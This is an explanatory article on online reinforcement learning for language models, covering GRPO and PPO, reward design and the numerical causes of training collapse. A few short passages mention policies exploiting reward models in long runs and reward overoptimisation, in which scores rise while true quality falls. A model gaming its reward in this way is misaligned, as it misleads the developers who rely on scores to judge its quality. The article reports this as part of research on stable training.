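# Stability, reward design and overfitting in online reinforcement learning for language models

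## What does it mean to train a language model online against a reward?

Online reinforcement learning is a way to improve a language model after its initial training on text. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number (the reward), and an optimiser changes the model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The updated model then writes new answers, and the process repeats, often for thousands of rounds. Developers first relied on the method to make assistants follow instructions and match human preferences. More recently, it has become a standard way to train models on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result.

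The vocabulary comes from older work on robots and games. The language model is the *policy*. Given any prompt and the text so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities. A *rollout* is a response the policy produces for training. In robotics, the surroundings react to each action in ways nobody fully controls. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) points out that text generation is simpler, because choosing a token only adds that token to the text. Models that use tools or web pages are the exception, and their rollouts are sequences of actions and replies.

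### One training cycle

DeepSeek published the settings of a large run in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The policy was a base model with no fine-tuning on human demonstrations. It produced 16 responses to each question, each up to 32,768 tokens long, a limit that DeepSeek later doubled. Fixed rules gave equal weight to whether the final answer was correct and whether the response set out its reasoning in the required format. The training software used the 16 scores to calculate each response's *advantage*, which is how much better it did than the average expected for its prompt. The software then updated the weights and repeated the process.

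Each update used 512 responses, 16 for each of 32 questions. The run lasted 10,400 updates, or about 1.6 passes through the question set. DeepSeek measured a rise in accuracy from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition.

To save time, DeepSeek generated 8,192 responses at once and split them into 16 batches, using each batch for one update. From the second batch onwards, the policy being trained differed slightly from the one that had generated the responses. This difference matters because of the formula the method is based on.

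### The policy gradient

For a prompt $x$, a response $y$ and weights $\theta$, the aim is to raise the average reward of the policy $\pi_\theta$. The *policy gradient* is the direction in which to change the weights:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\left[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)\right]$$

For each rollout, the algorithm finds the change in weights that would make that rollout more likely and multiplies it by the reward. It then averages the results over many rollouts. The update therefore pushes the model strongly towards responses with high rewards, weakly towards those with low positive rewards, and away from those with negative rewards.

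The average reward is the sum, over all possible responses, of each response's probability times its reward. The reward of a given response does not depend on the weights, so only the probabilities change when the weights do. Nobody can compute a sum over all possible responses, but the change in a probability equals the probability times the change in its logarithm, so each term can again be weighted by $\pi_\theta(y|x)$. This makes the sum an average over the policy's own responses, which we can estimate from samples that are easy to generate.

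The same step explains why the rollouts must come from the current policy. The average is over responses from $\pi_\theta$, and each update changes that policy's probabilities, so the old rollouts are no longer a sample from it. Jain (2025) concludes in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the developers of a code editor's suggestion model need fresh samples after each update. The estimate from fresh samples is still noisy, but it is right on average.

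Advantages, which are rewards minus a baseline such as the prompt's average reward, make the gradient estimate less noisy. If every response earned a reward between 9 and 10, the raw formula would push up the probability of every sampled response, and noise would obscure the useful differences between them. Subtracting the baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because probabilities sum to one and a constant push on all responses cancels out.

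### PPO, GRPO and the brakes on an update

Generating long responses is slow, so developers want several updates from each batch. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, warned that repeated steps on the same samples often lead to destructively large changes. Their algorithm, PPO, became the usual choice for training assistants. It relies on the *importance ratio*, which is the probability the current policy gives a token divided by the probability under the policy that sampled it:

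$$r_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t|x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t|x,y_{<t})}$$

Weighting each token by this ratio corrects for the age of the samples. The correction grows erratic as the two policies drift apart, since a few tokens with very large ratios can dominate the batch. PPO therefore adds *clipping*. For each token it maximises

$$\min\left(r_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(r_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\right)$$

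where $A_t$ is the advantage and $\epsilon$ is often 0.2. Suppose a token had probability 0.20 at sampling and now has 0.25, a ratio of 1.25. If its advantage is positive, it has already passed the limit of 1.2 and gets no further push. If its advantage is negative, the earlier updates have made a bad token more likely, and the formula leaves the correcting push in place.

Schulman and colleagues tested this on seven simulated robotics tasks with three runs each, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. Clipping at 0.2 scored 0.82, and the best of several alternative penalties scored 0.74. With neither clipping nor a penalty, the score was −0.39, mainly because one task ended far below the random policy. These networks were tiny, and the right setting for language models is less obvious. In the first reinforcement learning stage of the released R1 model, DeepSeek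 set $\epsilon$ to 10. At that value, the lower limit is negative and never applies, while the upper limit affects only tokens that have become more than eleven times as likely. *DeepSeek-R1* states that a tight limit loses learning signal and a loose one may cause instability.

PPO needs a baseline for every token. A separate *value model* supplies it by predicting the reward still to come for an unfinished response. This model is typically about as large as the policy. In the classic setup for learning from human feedback, developers run four models at once: the policy, the value model, a model that scores responses and a frozen reference model. The value model is also hard to train well, because the score usually arrives only at the last token. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025) left value models out of *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* because they had found no general and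 scalable way to make such models reliable.

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, does without one. DeepSeek researchers introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and the group's own average serves as the baseline:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{s_R}$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward of response $i$, $\bar R$ is the group's average reward, and $s_R$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

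GRPO keeps PPO's importance ratio and clipping but uses much less memory and computation. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes it as widely used for reasoning models. However, it assigns credit coarsely. In its basic form, every token in a response receives the same advantage, so a mistake in a solution that ends correctly gets as much credit as the step that corrected it.

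Clipping limits how far the policy moves from the one that sampled the current batch. It does nothing about slow drift over thousands of updates. For that, developers can compare the policy with a *reference model*, usually a frozen copy from before reinforcement learning. The measure is the *KL divergence*:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right]$$

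The KL divergence between the policy and the reference model is zero when the two agree, and grows as the policy gives more probability to texts that are unlikely under the reference model. A *KL penalty* subtracts this divergence, multiplied by a coefficient, from what the optimiser maximises. PPO implementations for language models usually include the penalty in each token's reward, whereas GRPO adds it to the objective as a separate term.

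Use of the KL penalty varies. *DeepSeekMath* used a coefficient of 0.04. The R1-Zero run used 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 updates, so the penalty kept the policy near its recent versions but let it move away from the original model. According to *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), recent large open systems have converged on dropping the penalty. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), however, reports that GRPO without a penalty collapsed when the reward was sparse. The models were small and trained from scratch, and the penalty kept them close to the sampling policy, so the result is more relevant to reusing samples than to using a fixed reference model.

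*Entropy* measures how spread out the policy's next-token probabilities are. At one position it is $-\sum_w \pi_\theta(w)\log\pi_\theta(w)$, summed over the vocabulary. It is 0 when one token has all the probability and about 1.39 when four tokens are equally likely. Training needs some variety, since a policy that always writes the same answer leaves the optimiser with nothing to compare.

### A GRPO step with numbers

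If two of eight responses to a prompt are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct response gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, about −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero because the mean has been subtracted from each reward. The optimiser raises the probability of tokens in the correct responses and lowers the probability of tokens in the wrong ones, until clipping cuts off the gradient from individual tokens.

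The size of the push depends on how rare success is:

| Correct responses out of 8 | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none correct | 0 |
| 1 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.500 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | none wrong |

A single success among failures gets a large weight, and so does a single failure among successes. Dividing by the standard deviation produces part of this effect, and Shen and colleagues trace statistical biases in GRPO to this division. Zheng and colleagues only subtract the mean, which would give +0.75 and −0.25 in the example.

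In the top and bottom rows of the table, the eight responses are all right or all wrong, so every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. As *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes, only the KL term then influences the weights. Such prompts are common. If the policy solves a problem 5% of the time and the attempts are independent, a group of eight responses has about a 66% chance of containing no success, while a group of 64 has about a 4% chance. This is one reason to sample many responses per prompt, and the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) observes that GRPO often uses far more than PPO. DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, keeps only prompts with at least one correct and one incorrect response, according to the formula in *Sparse but Critical* (2026).

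### Two meanings of "online"

In most research papers, "online" means that the policy being trained generates the responses during the run, and *online training* has that meaning here. It doesn't require users, and the prompts usually come from a fixed list. The R1-Zero run, for example, reused its prompts but generated new responses each time.

Companies also use "online" for learning from people who are using a deployed product, which is called *live-feedback training*. Cursor, the maker of the code editor that Jain describes, releases a checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) to its users, records which suggestions they accept, and trains on the result. The company reported in September 2025 that one such round took 1.5 to 2 hours. Live-feedback training is also online in the research sense as long as the responses come from the current checkpoint, which makes the data *on-policy*.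 If developers train on last month's logs, the reward still comes from real users, but the data are *off-policy*, meaning that a different or earlier policy produced them.

Both differ from training on a fixed dataset. The best-known method of that kind is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which in its standard form learns from pairs of responses collected and ranked beforehand. It is simpler and takes less compute, since nothing has to be generated during training. But the data contain an earlier model's mistakes, which may differ from the ones the policy makes now.

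*DeepSeekMath* compares fine-tuning a 1.3-billion-parameter model only on correct solutions from the initial model with fine-tuning it only on correct solutions from the policy as it changed. The two versions performed alike at first, when the policy still resembled its starting point, but the online version did clearly better later. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) found a similar advantage for online training. It also found that policies trained on fixed data became better at telling which of two responses was preferable but worse at writing good ones. Using larger models did not appear to close the gap. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) argues theoretically that learners have an exponentially larger overhead when they only see samples from the starting model.

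DPO-style methods can also train on pairs that developers refresh from the current policy, so the boundary between offline and online training is not sharp. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) places this kind of training between the two. It adds that in any online training, the optimiser has almost nothing to reinforce if the policy almost never produces a desirable behaviour.

### Where the reward comes from

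A *reward model* is a language model that developers train on judgements about responses so that it can score new ones. It typically learns from pairs of responses. The difference between their scores gives the predicted probability that a judge prefers one to the other, and a one-point lead corresponds to about 73%. The judge can be a human or another model. For R1's helpfulness reward, DeepSeek used 66,000 pairs that another of its models had ranked.

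A *verifier* is a program that checks the model's response, for example by comparing a final number with the known answer or by running code against tests. *DeepSeek-R1* relied on verifiers for reasoning tasks because its developers had seen policies exploit reward models in long runs. Verifiers only work for tasks whose answers can be checked.

Where none does, developers can use a *model judge*, a language model instructed to assess the response. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes a judge that gives a yes or no on the whole response, and a finer-grained one that uses a checklist. With the checklist, a response that meets two of three requirements gets a reward of 2/3 instead of 0. This lets the model learn from partial success, but it also rewards incomplete answers.

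*Live users* supply the reward when a product records what they accept, reject or rate. These reactions come from real use, but what a user does in the moment may differ from what serves them well.

### What counts as stable, and what can go wrong

Zheng and colleagues call training stable when the training reward and independent benchmark scores both improve steadily and the model's internal state changes smoothly. They track that state by plotting entropy and the KL divergence between the probabilities that the sampling software and the training software compute for the same weights. When they removed the correction for this *training-inference mismatch*, entropy dropped sharply and the run soon collapsed.

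A stable run can still produce mediocre results. In the same experiments, dividing each response's contribution by its length, as the original GRPO does, left training stable but lowered the final results. A run can also be stable in this sense when its reward leaves out part of what the developers wanted, as long as the chosen benchmarks leave it out too.

Three kinds of failure have different symptoms and need different remedies. In a failure of *optimisation*, the updates themselves go wrong, and the training reward stalls or falls. In a failure of the *reward*, the optimiser works and the score keeps rising, on new prompts as well as training prompts, but a better measure of quality stops improving or declines. Optimising a reward model past that point is called *overoptimisation*. In a failure of *generalisation*, the model really does improve on the training prompts, but not on others.

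More than one of these can occur in the same run. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes training a model to write programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier proves that code meets its specification. The reward rose quickly over about 13 passes through the data and some 200,000 calls to the verifier. The average reward was lower on validation problems than in training, which is consistent with overfitting. Programs that compiled but failed verification also earned partial credit, so part of the rise may not have come from more correct programs. Testing on held-out problems can reveal the overfitting, but detecting the weakness in the reward requires counting verified programs separately.

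Generalisation can fail over time as well. A policy may fit this week's user feedback but serve next month's users worse, or it may lose older skills as it learns a new one. Testing on held-out data from the same week and task will not detect either problem.

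## Why can an improving run suddenly collapse?

A run can improve for a long time and then lose its gains within a few updates. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a GRPO run on a 30-billion-parameter model. The model's average score on four mathematics benchmarks reached 62% at step 55, and the run collapsed at step 60.

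A *collapse* is a sudden and usually lasting fall in reward and measured quality. It can have ordinary causes, such as a badly chosen learning rate or a faulty reward, but much of the recent research concerns the training-inference mismatch, in which the software that samples responses and the software that trains on them assign different probabilities to the same token. By the time one run collapsed, the two probabilities differed by more than a factor of two for one token in ten.

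### Why the same weights give different probabilities

Developers generate rollouts with software built for fast text generation, such as vLLM or SGLang, and compute the updates with training software, such as FSDP or Megatron. Both load the same weights and, in theory, do the same calculation. But computers round intermediate results, so the order in which a program adds numbers affects the total.

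In BF16, a common 16-bit number format for training, the order of addition can change the result. BF16 keeps eight significant binary digits, so between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers. Adding 1 to 256 rounds back to 256, and so does adding another 1. Adding the two 1s first and then 256 gives 258. Real programs usually keep running totals at higher precision, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it.

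The two kinds of software add in different orders because they use different *kernels*, the low-level routines that run on the graphics processor. The sampler also produces tokens one at a time, while the training software processes a whole response in parallel. Even the sampler alone can produce different results for the same input, because the number of requests it is handling changes how the processor divides up its sums. Some developers sample in an 8-bit format, FP8, to save time, which widens the gap between the sampler and the training software.

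The mismatch between the sampler and the training software barely affects most tokens. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) traces one sentence by an 8-billion-parameter model in which the two agreed closely at most positions. After "The problem states", however, the sampler chose "that", while the training software gave the highest probability to a colon and a line break. In training runs with a smaller model, the average gap in log probability was tiny, but the largest gap in a batch could reach about 1.0, a factor of 2.7 in probability.

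### How small errors compound

The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so their errors multiply too. If the importance ratio were 1.001 at every token, the ratio for the whole response would be 2.7 after 1,000 tokens and about 22,000 after 10,000. This is a worst case for errors of that size, because real errors vary in sign and partly cancel. With random signs, the same errors would typically change the probability of a 10,000-token response by only about 10%.

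But some real errors are much larger than 0.1%. Ma and colleagues had the 30-billion-parameter model answer 2,048 mathematics problems, at about 10,000 tokens per response. The KL divergence between the sampler and the training software was about 0.0015 per token, which adds up to about 15 over a typical response. The training software therefore typically gave a response a probability about three million times lower than the sampler did.

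Nobody can train reliably with weights that erratic, so most algorithms weight each token by its own ratio. Yet the reward belongs to the whole response. Zheng and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, derived in December 2025 when this substitution is justified. Let $\mu_{\text{old}}$ be the policy as the sampler computes it, and $\pi_\theta$ the policy being trained. The quantity to maximise is

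$$\mathcal{J}^{\text{seq}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu_{\text{old}}}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\mu_{\text{old}}(y|x)}\,R(x,y)\right]$$

The ratio for the response is the product of the token ratios. If each token ratio is $1+\delta_t$, with $\delta_t$ small, then

$$\prod_t(1+\delta_t)=1+\sum_t\delta_t+\text{products of two or more }\delta\text{s}$$

Dropping the products leaves $1+\sum_t\delta_t$, which differs from the sum of the token ratios only by a constant and so has the same gradient. The token-level objective is therefore a first-order approximation to the sequence-level one. The approximation gets worse as the ratios move away from 1 and as the sequence gets longer. With a ratio of 1.001 at every token, it is within 0.005% of the product over 10 tokens, but it gives 2 instead of 2.7 over 1,000 tokens and 11 instead of 22,000 over 10,000.

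The importance ratio has two parts:

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t|x,y_{<t})}{\mu_{\text{old}}(y_t|x,y_{<t})}=\underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t|x,y_{<t})}{\mu_{\text{old}}(y_t|x,y_{<t})}}_{\text{mismatch}}\times\underbrace{\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t|x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t|x,y_{<t})}}_{\text{staleness}}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the sampling policy with its probabilities recomputed by the training software. The mismatch factor compares the probabilities that the sampling and training software compute from the same weights. The staleness factor compares the training software's probabilities under the old and new weights, and it moves away from 1 as training updates the policy after sampling.

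Many implementations of PPO and GRPO use only the staleness factor. On the first update after sampling, that factor equals 1 however large the mismatch is, so clipping is not triggered. The usual correction, *truncated importance sampling*, multiplies each token's contribution by the mismatch factor, up to a cap. Zheng and colleagues set the cap at 5, and removing the correction made their runs collapse.

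### Mixture-of-experts models and routing replay

A mixture-of-experts layer sends each token through only a few of its sub-networks, or experts. A router scores all the experts and picks the highest-scoring ones. If two experts are nearly tied for the last available place, a tiny rounding error can change which of them processes the token, and therefore which calculation is performed.

Ma and colleagues found that about 10% of routing decisions differed between the two programs, and that 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. The KL divergence was 0.0015 per token, compared with 0.00064 for a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token. A weight update can change which experts the router picks, so routing also affects the staleness factor.

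*Routing replay* fixes the choice of experts while the optimiser computes an update. It comes in two forms:

- **Vanilla routing replay** reuses the experts that the training software picks with the old weights. It prevents later updates on the same batch from changing the routing.
- **Rollout routing replay** records the experts that the sampler used and reuses those. It also removes routing differences between the two programs.

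With rollout routing replay, the KL divergence in Ma and colleagues' test fell to 0.00075, close to the dense model's figure. The router can still learn because the software recalculates each recorded expert's weight.

Both forms of replay introduce a bias, because the optimiser improves a policy with fixed routing, while the deployed model's routing is not fixed. Vanilla replay leaves the first update on each batch unbiased, since the weights haven't changed yet and the routing would have been the same without replay, but rollout replay alters every update.

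Zheng and colleagues compared the two on a 30-billion-parameter model with 4,096 mathematics problems. They sampled in FP8 and trained in BF16 to make the mismatch large. Each update used 1,024 responses, and they varied how many updates they took from one round of sampling:

| Updates per round of sampling | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 | Importance weights alone worked best, and rollout replay brought no gain |
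| 2 | Runs without clipping or without replay collapsed early, and vanilla replay did best |
| 4 | Clipping and replay were again necessary, and rollout replay did best |
| 8 | Rollout replay did best, while vanilla replay could not keep training stable |

The proposed explanation is that the bias from rollout replay outweighs its benefit when the data are fresh, while the benefit is larger when the policy has changed more. Stable runs reached similar peak scores regardless of how many updates they took per round. In a separate test, three versions of a smaller model, each fine-tuned on answers from a different model, also reached similar scores after reinforcement learning. This suggests that keeping a long run stable can matter more than the choice of starting data.

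Ma and colleagues reached a different conclusion about fresh data. With one update per round, their run with rollout replay and no importance weights stayed stable for all 180 steps and reached an average score of 71.8%. A run with truncated importance weights reached 66.2% and collapsed at step 105. Zheng and colleagues' run with replay but no importance weights soon failed. They suggest the results differ because Ma and colleagues' runs were short and sampled in BF16, which causes less mismatch.

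Evidence on rollout replay from newer training systems is mixed. *Relax* (2026) reports that it reduced the mismatch by about 38%, but the reward rose the same way with and without it. *Miles v0.1* (2026) reports that several of the system's standard configurations use rollout replay, but its reference run for the GLM-5.2 model does not. Rollout replay therefore seems most useful when the mismatch is large or when developers reuse each batch many times.

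### Does the mismatch alone cause collapse?

A growing mismatch often accompanies a collapse, but it could be a symptom of another problem. To test this, *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* introduces VeXact, sampling software that produces exactly the same token probabilities as the training software. VeXact uses the same model code and kernels as the training software, and it always adds numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size. Comparing it with ordinary sampling software shows the effect of the mismatch.

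The first comparison used REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, with a single update per batch, which excluded staleness as a cause. On a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, the run with ordinary sampling improved until step 280. Its training reward then fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell from 29.3% to 6.7%. The VeXact run kept improving and reached a training reward of 0.753 and an AIME accuracy of 53.4%. A 1.7-billion-parameter dense model was also more stable with VeXact, so the problem is not confined to mixture-of-experts models.

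A second comparison used GRPO on the 1.7-billion-parameter model, with several updates per batch. VeXact kept the training reward at about 0.93. The ordinary sampler failed with both of the usual ways to obtain the old probabilities for the importance ratio:

- **Recomputation:** the training software calculates the old probabilities again. The reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 over 650 steps, partly recovered and dropped to almost zero after step 1,665.
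- **Bypass:** the training software uses the probabilities that the sampler recorded. The reward fell to about 0.4 and did not drop to zero.

Recomputation leaves the mismatch out of the ratio. The resulting error shifted the contributions of tokens with positive and negative advantages by different amounts, which biased the updates. The KL divergence between the old and new policies stayed close to VeXact's for the first 700 steps, even as the reward fell, so developers who monitored only this divergence would have missed the problem.

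Bypass puts the right probability in the denominator, but the optimiser still adjusts probabilities as the training software computes them, and the sampler's probabilities may not change in the same way. In the first ten steps of a small test on school mathematics problems, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the wrong direction for their advantage, compared with none when using VeXact.

These experiments are good evidence that mismatch is enough to cause a collapse. The GRPO result held for three random seeds and for a small Llama model. But all the tasks were mathematical, and the experiments do not show that every collapse starts this way.

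### Why the mismatch grows during training

The mismatch between the two programs can change during training, even though both load identical weights at every step. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Precision* that it depends on how the optimiser changes the weights. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with one update per batch. Near step 300, validation accuracy collapsed and the mismatch jumped. The size of the gradient had been rising, although a model that has learned most of what its training data offer should have less left to correct. They concluded that noise increasingly dominated the updates.

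When they lowered the learning rate from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-7}$, the mismatch stayed small. For one small update, the expected progress minus the damage from noise is roughly

$$\eta\,\|\nabla J\|^2-\frac{L\eta^2}{2}\left(\text{variance}+\text{bias}^2\right)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $L$ is a limit on how sharply the gradient can change. The formula leaves out the direct effect of the bias, which can help or hurt and shrinks in proportion to the learning rate, as the useful progress does. Halving the learning rate halves the useful progress but cuts the damage from noise to a quarter. Zhang and colleagues suspect that noisy updates move the weights into regions where rounding errors have larger effects, but they leave this as an open question.

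A low learning rate from the start would waste the early part of the run, when training is safe and fast, so Zhang and colleagues use response length to decide when to lower it. They prove that, without a correction, the error in the gradient is at most a constant times the square of the number of tokens, so tripling the response length makes this limit nine times as high. The limit grows this quickly because each token adds its own error and follows text that has drifted further from what the training software would have produced.

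In their runs, the average response grew quickly around step 100, from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000. They halved the learning rate at regular intervals, down to a tenth of the original rate, and found that the best interval was about 1.8 times the step at which this surge occurred. On the 4-billion-parameter model, the surge came at step 110. Halving the rate every 125 or 204 steps prevented a collapse, while halving it every 250 steps only delayed it. On an 8-billion-parameter model, the surge came at step 90, and halving the rate every 160 steps worked best.

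The factor of 1.8 comes from two models of the same family, so it is only a starting point for developers. Counting passes through the data is probably a worse guide. When Zhang and colleagues used only a quarter of their dataset, training collapsed slightly later than with the full dataset, despite many more repetitions of each example.

The VeXact experiments prevented collapse by removing only the mismatch between the two programs, and the learning-rate experiment prevented it by only making the updates smaller. These results are compatible, because either change should be enough if collapse requires both an initial numerical gap and large, noisy updates.

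Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking*, propose a more specific mechanism. If an algorithm consistently gives some tokens too much or too little weight, the optimiser maximises the intended objective plus an unintended term. This term pushes the model's parameters in a similar direction at every step, so its effects accumulate. Dong and colleagues call this *objective-level hacking* by analogy with reward hacking, although it can happen even when the verifier works perfectly.

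They tested the idea on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, starting from a setup in which the mismatch did not grow abnormally. Giving 20% more weight to tokens with a probability below 0.1 made it grow, and larger changes made it grow faster. Reducing the weight of those tokens also made it grow. When the researchers instead multiplied token weights by random numbers with an average of 1, the mismatch did not grow abnormally, because random errors average out rather than repeatedly pushing the policy in the same direction, as systematic errors do.

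In Dong and colleagues' experiments, the mismatch grew faster when the upper clipping limit on the importance ratio was 1.2 than when it was 1.28. Zheng and colleagues, however, had found that runs with reused batches collapsed without clipping. Both findings can be true, because clipping limits staleness but also removes the contributions of selected tokens, which changes the balance among the rest. Dong and colleagues compared tighter and looser limits but did not test removing them. In their setup, the mismatch did not show the same growth when they clipped whole responses instead of single tokens.

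This account also helps explain why a collapse can look sudden. The two programs differ most on low-probability tokens. This mismatch distorts those tokens' weights, and training on the distorted objective increases the mismatch, which distorts the weights further. *When Speed Kills Stability* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) had already described a similar "vicious cycle". The effect can be almost invisible for hundreds of steps and then grow quickly. Dong and colleagues also report that going back to an earlier checkpoint or changing the data did not prevent the collapse, perhaps because the earlier checkpoint already contained the bias.

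The loop is stronger in mixture-of-experts models. Over the same number of steps, Dong and colleagues' measure of mismatch rose from 0.0142 to 0.0266 in a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, but only from 0.0106 to 0.0108 in a dense model with 7 billion. The two runs used different training data, so architecture may not account for the whole difference.

### What the remedies correct and what they cost

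| Remedy | What it corrects | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated importance weights | The weight of each token, up to a cap | Bias from the cap, which needs tuning |
| Sequence masking | Responses on which the two programs disagree too much | Discarded rollouts, and a threshold to tune |
| Rollout routing replay | Different choices of experts | Bias, and extra data to store and move |
| FP16 instead of BF16 | Part of the rounding error | A narrower range of numbers |
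| Identical kernels | The mismatch itself | Slower sampling and more engineering |
| Lower learning rate | Growth of the mismatch | Slower learning if the reduction comes too early |

Li and Liu (2025) distinguish two kinds of harm from mismatch. Bias pushes the optimiser towards the wrong solution, and variance can stall its progress. Exact importance weights for whole responses would remove the bias, but a few enormous weights would dominate the batch. Capping the weights limits their influence but brings back some bias. *Sequence masking* drops the whole response when its accumulated mismatch exceeds a threshold.

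Results for these corrections vary. On Zhang and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model, only truncated weights for single tokens prevented a collapse. Most other variants delayed it, but the eventual collapse was worse than with no correction. In the VeXact experiments, combining truncated token weights with sequence masking came closest to the run without mismatch. Masking worked better there when it used only the mismatch factor. The full importance ratio also includes the intended changes from training, so masking on it can discard useful responses.

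Studies also disagree about whether FP16 stabilises training. FP16 uses the same 16 bits as BF16 but gives three more of them to precision and three fewer to range, so it can represent 257 exactly, which BF16 can't, but overflows above 65,504. According to Zhang and colleagues, Qi and colleagues proposed it in 2025 to make training more stable. When Zhang and colleagues tried it, their run collapsed much as it had with BF16, and their learning-rate schedule then stabilised it. FP16 makes rounding errors smaller, but the two programs still do their calculations in different orders, so their results can differ.

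Using identical kernels removes the cause and makes the other numerical corrections unnecessary. These kernels are slower, because the fastest way to divide up a calculation depends on the batch size, and they must divide it the same way for every batch size. DeepSeek has developed faster kernels of this type for its V4 model, so the slowdown may shrink.

How much rollout routing replay slows a run depends mostly on the software around it. The sampler must record every expert choice for every token. With 48 expert layers and eight experts per token, this takes about 50 megabytes for a 32,768-token response. Ma and colleagues measured a slowdown of 3.45%. *Relax* reports that training steps took 32% longer on veRL, a widely used training system, but only 1.9% longer on its own system, which moves the data in the background.

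Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies*, propose changing the objective. Users receive answers from the sampling software, so they argue that training should improve the policy as that software runs it. If $J$ is the average reward and $k$ numbers the updates, the improvement has three parts:

$$J(\mu_{k+1})-J(\mu_k)=\left[J(\mu_{k+1})-J(\pi_{k+1})\right]+\left[J(\pi_{k+1})-J(\pi_k)\right]+\left[J(\pi_k)-J(\mu_k)\right]$$

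Standard training works on the middle part, the improvement as the training software measures it. The first part is the gap between the training software and the sampler after the update, and the last part is the gap before it. Liang and colleagues handle the last two parts together with truncated importance weights. To check the first part, they load the updated model weights into the sampler, generate answers to validation questions, and test whether the training software favours the good answers more strongly than the sampler does. If it does so by more than a set tolerance, the gain may exist only in the training software, and they return to the previous checkpoint.

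They tested this with FP8 sampling, which makes the mismatch large, and averaged the scores over five mathematics benchmarks:

| Method | 4-billion-parameter model | 1.7-billion-parameter model | Stable to the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 64.4% | 50.9% | No |
| Masking | 63.4% | 51.7% | No |
| Learning-rate decay | 65.7% | 52.2% | No |
| Liang and colleagues' method | 66.7% | 54.0% | Yes |

Learning-rate decay improved the scores but did not keep these runs stable, so smaller updates may not be enough when the sampler's precision is very low. The method used by Liang and colleagues has a modest advantage over learning-rate decay of one to two percentage points, but a control experiment gives stronger evidence that it improves stability. When they used only the rollback step, they rejected 53.5% of updates and the run stayed stable. When they rejected 67.0% of updates at random, the run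 still collapsed, so the benefit doesn't come just from making fewer updates. However, the method needs extra sampling after every update and discards much of the work already done. It also doesn't guarantee improvement, because the check is only an estimate.

### Agents that use tools

Models that run commands or search the web face the same numerical problem over much longer rollouts. Changing one token in a command can change the reply, and everything the model writes afterwards depends on that reply. Liu and colleagues consider the cycle of growing mismatch especially severe when training models for this kind of work or for long reasoning.

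Ma and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model to fix software bugs over several rounds of commands and replies. With plain GRPO, the run collapsed after about 90 steps, and the model solved 31.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks. With rollout routing replay, the run stayed stable and the model solved 38.6%. The sampler can store the expert choices alongside the intermediate results it already keeps from earlier rounds, so it doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation to recover them.

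In large agent runs, some tasks take much longer than others, so developers often let the sampler continue while the training software updates the weights. A single rollout can then contain tokens from several versions of the policy, and staleness and mismatch occur together. *Miles v0.1* warns that routing replay may have only a limited effect in such runs, because many other differences contribute to the gap between the sampler and the trainer. According to *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference*, Marek and Ryabinin found in 2026 that clipping works against staleness but fails against numerical mismatch.

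## How old can training samples be before they do harm?

Whether old rollouts do harm depends on how far the policy has moved since it generated them and how the algorithm handles the difference, so they don't become harmful at a fixed age. Some runs have collapsed on rollouts at most ten updates old, while others have learned well from rollouts up to a thousand updates old.

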